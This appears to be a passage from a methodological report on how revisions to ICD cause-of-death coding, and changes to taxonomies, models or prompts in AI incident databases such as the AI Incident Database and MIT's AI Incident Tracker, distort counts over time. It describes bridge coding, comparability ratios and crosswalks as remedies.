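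Nakamura and colleagues suggest having several models label every text and sending people the ones on which the models disagree. This is a good way to find unclear rules, but people would never see the texts that every model got wrong in the same way. People should also label a random sample of the texts on which the models agree, without seeing the models' labels. If two people independently find harassment in 20 of 200 such texts and the models find it in 8, the project has a problem that agreement scores between models would not have revealed. The project has to repeat this check whenever it changes its model.

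## How can a classification be revised without breaking comparisons over time?

Statisticians can code the same set of cases under both the old and the new rules, then use the difference to adjust the older counts. Health agencies have long done this with death certificates. The method works well for totals but not for individual cases. No AI incident database seems to have published such an adjustment, although producing one now takes little work with language models.

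### Why counts jump

The ICD has had a new edition roughly every ten years since 1900, because medicine keeps changing. The United States switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10 for coding deaths in 1999, which raised the number of categories from about 5,000 to about 8,000. A heart attack had one code in ICD-9 and six in ICD-10. Transient ischaemic attack moved from the circulatory chapter to the nervous system chapter. Some of the rules for choosing the underlying cause of death also changed, which the list of categories didn't show.

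Any of these changes can alter a count even when people's health has not changed. American deaths attributed to influenza and pneumonia fell 30.7%, from 91,871 in 1998 to 63,686 in 1999, and the new edition caused almost all of the decline.

### Coding the same deaths twice

The remedy is bridge coding, which means coding the same records under both editions. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, did this for 1,852,671 American deaths from 1996, or 80% of that year's total. The deaths already had ICD-9 codes, and software assigned most of the ICD-10 codes. The sample wasn't random, because it left out most of the certificates that the software couldn't process. For each cause they calculated

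comparability ratio = deaths under the new edition / deaths under the old edition

A ratio of 1 means that both editions give the same total. For influenza and pneumonia the ratio was 0.6982, because ICD-10 applies one rule to pneumonia much more broadly than ICD-9 did. The rule replaces the condition selected as the cause of death if it is an obvious consequence of another condition, so many deaths moved from pneumonia to heart disease, stroke or cancer.

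Alzheimer's disease moved the other way, with a ratio of 1.5536. Under ICD-9, a doctor had to give a definite diagnosis of Alzheimer's, and a phrase such as "Alzheimer's-type dementia" was coded as presenile dementia. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's counts. For 1996, the disease was outside the ten leading causes of death under ICD-9 and eighth under ICD-10.

Anderson and colleagues corrected the 1998 pneumonia count by multiplying it by the ratio, which gives 64,144 (91,871 × 0.6982). The 1999 count of 63,686 is only 0.7% lower.

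Changes in coders' default assumptions also affected the counts. ICD-9 coders assumed that a fracture with no stated cause came from a fall, and ICD-10 coders do not, so recorded deaths from falls dropped by 16%. Changing an AI harm database's default assumption about causal links would affect its counts in the same way.

### What the ratio can't correct

The two counts in the ratio have to cover the same group of causes. Miniño and Anderson, in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability*, warn about an old heading, "Accidents and adverse effects", that American statisticians later split. If the new count covers only accidents and the old one covers both, the ratio reflects the split as well as the new rules.

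Ratios also go out of date. Death certificates with terms that ICD-9 classified as presenile dementia became more common between 1996 and 1998, and Anderson and colleagues estimate that the Alzheimer's ratio had risen to at least 1.69 for 1998 deaths. Applying the 1996 ratio to the 22,725 Alzheimer's deaths of 1998 would give a figure about 3,100 too low.

A comparability ratio can be near 1 even when many deaths change category. The ratio for cancer was 1.0068, but a substantial number of deaths entered the category and others left it. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* uses 2,296,922 double-coded deaths to measure how well the two editions match case by case. Sensitivity ranged from 0.26 to 1.00 depending on the cause, so in the worst category only about a quarter of the deaths stayed where they had been. A comparability ratio can correct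 the national total for such a cause, but it can't identify which patients died of it.

The change from ICD-10 to ICD-11 will need the same work. *Transitioning health data systems* (Harb, Sinno and colleagues, 2026) compared causes of death in Lebanon under the two editions. Seventeen of the 20 leading causes were the same, though in a different order. But the ratio of deaths from noncommunicable diseases to deaths from communicable diseases was 3.4 under ICD-10 and 2.3 under ICD-11.

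### Yearly updates and new software

Most revisions are much smaller than a new edition. American hospitals get a list of new, revised and deleted diagnosis codes every October, so analysts know where to look for a break in the data. A deleted code stays valid for older records, so analysts can still read those records. If narrower codes have replaced it, analysts can add up their counts to continue the series.

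A software update can have the same effect as a new rule. The Office for National Statistics (ONS), which codes deaths in England and Wales, switched to a new version of its Iris software in January 2020. Both versions used ICD-10, but the new one included later amendments to the rules. ONS first ran it on 42,413 deaths from 2017, taking one week from each quarter so that seasonal illnesses wouldn't distort the result. More than 98% of the deaths stayed in the same ICD-10 chapter, but the number coded to infections fell from 430 to 345 (19.8%), mainly because the new rules more often attribute a death from sepsis to a serious illness that came before it.

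Two versions can therefore agree closely overall and still differ on a small category. ONS also cautions that its sample was too small for rare causes. ONS describes the ratio as old divided by new in its text but divides new by old in its table, so anyone who publishes a ratio should state which count is the numerator. When the software changed again in January 2022, ONS published new ratios and described the combined effect of both updates.

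### Checking the coders as well as the counts

Bridge coding measures how the new rules change the totals, but not how well ordinary coders apply them. To measure that, auditors would have to recode hospital records from before and after the change, in the kind of audit Henderson and colleagues carried out in Victoria. If agreement fell from, say, 86% to 78% and recovered a year later, the coders probably needed time to learn. If it stayed low, the new categories may be harder to tell apart.

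Ontario's recoding study covered only the first two years of ICD-10, so it can't show whether the switch itself reduced agreement between coders. Even steady agreement across a switch wouldn't make the counts comparable, because the totals can change even when coders follow each edition's rules perfectly.

### Categories that age

AI taxonomies will probably need revising more often than the ICD, because the technology changes faster than diseases do. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a taxonomy based on AI methods and written before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Most incidents would now fall under "other", but repeatedly revising the taxonomy to keep up would break comparisons over time. Sidhu and colleagues list this as an open problem.

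Keeping the technology out of the harm categories helps preserve comparisons over time. People could lose money to a fraudulent letter, a cloned voice or a faked video call, and "financial loss" fits all three. The method can go in a separate field, which developers can revise without changing the harm counts.

Since May 2025, the AI Incident Database has had a written policy on admitting new taxonomies, the *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025). The editors prefer contributors who will maintain their taxonomy and keep applying it to new incidents. Categories should have unique identifiers and, ideally, map onto other major taxonomies. These conditions are sensible, but the policy doesn't require version numbers or double coding when a taxonomy changes.

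Continuing to apply a classification matters because a gap in labelling can look like a fall in harm. The AI Incident Database lists 988 incidents with labels from a taxonomy developed at MIT. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that incident numbers had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026.

### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches each category in one scheme to a category in another. It takes less work than bridge coding because nobody has to look at any cases, but for the same reason it misses changes in the coding rules. The pneumonia codes of ICD-9 correspond neatly to a block of codes in ICD-10, so a crosswalk would not have revealed the 30% drop.

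Crosswalks also lose detail. The seven-category classifier mentioned earlier, which da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) describe in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, merges the twelve hazards of AILuminate. To compare results with AILuminate, they expand each category back into its original hazards, which they call "a lossy but consistent transformation". If AILuminate's categories contain 40 cases of hate and 10 of defamation, the classifier's merged category should contain 50, but no one can recover the two original counts from that total.

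Even the merged totals may not match, because Da Cruz Filho and colleagues widened their category for harmful advice and added leaks of confidential company information to their category for privacy and intellectual property. AILuminate has no hazard for such leaks.

A good crosswalk marks where codes don't match exactly. CIHI's *Canadian Stability Analysis* labels each link between a Canadian code and its ICD-11 counterpart as equivalent, broader, narrower or without a match. An AI project could easily use the same labels, but people would still have to check the links. Ahmed et al. (2026) reviewed methods for mapping codes between ICD versions and found that all of them relied on experts to judge accuracy.

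### Relabelling the whole archive

People who run AI incident databases can relabel every old case, which hospitals mostly cannot do. One reason Mylius gave for building a language-model classifier is that it can apply a new taxonomy to incidents that people had sorted under an older one. The classifier now runs MIT's AI Incident Tracker. *Incident Tracker* (2025), the notes on an update that June, describes reclassifying the whole dataset after changes to how the tool processes reports. The same update replaced the 0-to-10 severity scale with a 1-to-5 scale and new definitions.

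After such an update, all the incidents have labels from the same version, so a chart made from them has no break, but readers can't compare it with charts published earlier. They can't convert the old severity scores by halving them, because the definitions changed along with the numbers.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts incidents by the risk levels in the EU's AI Act, but its figures from different dates are hard to compare. An older page put 35% of incidents in the high-risk class. MIT now gives 26%, and neither page explains the difference. The older page's other figures imply an archive of about 1,200 incidents, of which roughly 425 were high-risk. According to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*, the archive has since grown to about 1,600, and 26% of that is about 415. The number of high-risk incidents therefore didn't rise, even though the archive gained nearly 400 incidents. It seems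 likelier that relabelling moved some old incidents out of that class than that almost none of the new ones were high-risk.

MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot that compared the current model, Claude Sonnet 4, with seven others on ten incidents. MIT plans to reclassify the full database with a newly chosen model and revised instructions.

### A ratio for every model change

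Changing the model or the prompt revises the classification, even if the codebook stays the same. Mylius's original tool used "the latest version of Claude Sonnet", so a new release could have changed the labels without anyone on the project deciding to change them.

Bridge coding takes little work in this case, because a project can apply the old and new versions to the same archive. For example, it could do this for 1,600 incidents and count those labelled as privacy violations under each version.

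| | New version: privacy | New version: not privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Old version: privacy | 170 | 30 |
| Old version: not privacy | 70 | 1,330 |

The two versions agree on 94% of incidents, but the count rises from 200 to 240, a ratio of 1.20. If an earlier report counted 50 privacy incidents in 2024, the comparable figure under the new version is about 60. The project should publish all four numbers, because the ratio alone doesn't show the 30 incidents that lost the label.

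Some of these changes may be due to chance. When MIT ran each model three times on the same incidents, average self-consistency ranged from 69% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for Claude Opus 4.6. The project should therefore run the old version a second time. If 25 incidents lose the privacy label and 25 gain it on that run, the 30 losses in the table are close to what chance alone produces, but the 70 gains probably reflect a real difference between the versions.

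A project that changes both the model and the prompt, as MIT plans to, should also run the new model with the old prompt. Otherwise it can't tell which change moved the counts. Companies withdraw old models, so the project needs to do all this while the old one is still available. It should keep the old labels afterwards.

The ratio doesn't show which version is right, so people still need to label a sample. MIT intends to set aside incidents for this, because it refined its instructions on the same ten incidents it used for testing.

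Relabelling also can't supply facts missing from the old reports. Suppose a project adds a category for harms caused by AI agents acting without a person's approval. Reports from 2018 may not mention whether anyone approved the system's actions, because few journalists thought to ask. The new model would have to mark those incidents "unspecified", and the chart would show a rise in unapproved actions that partly reflects better reporting. Publishing the number of "unspecified" cases for each year would let readers see how much of the rise could come from better reporting.
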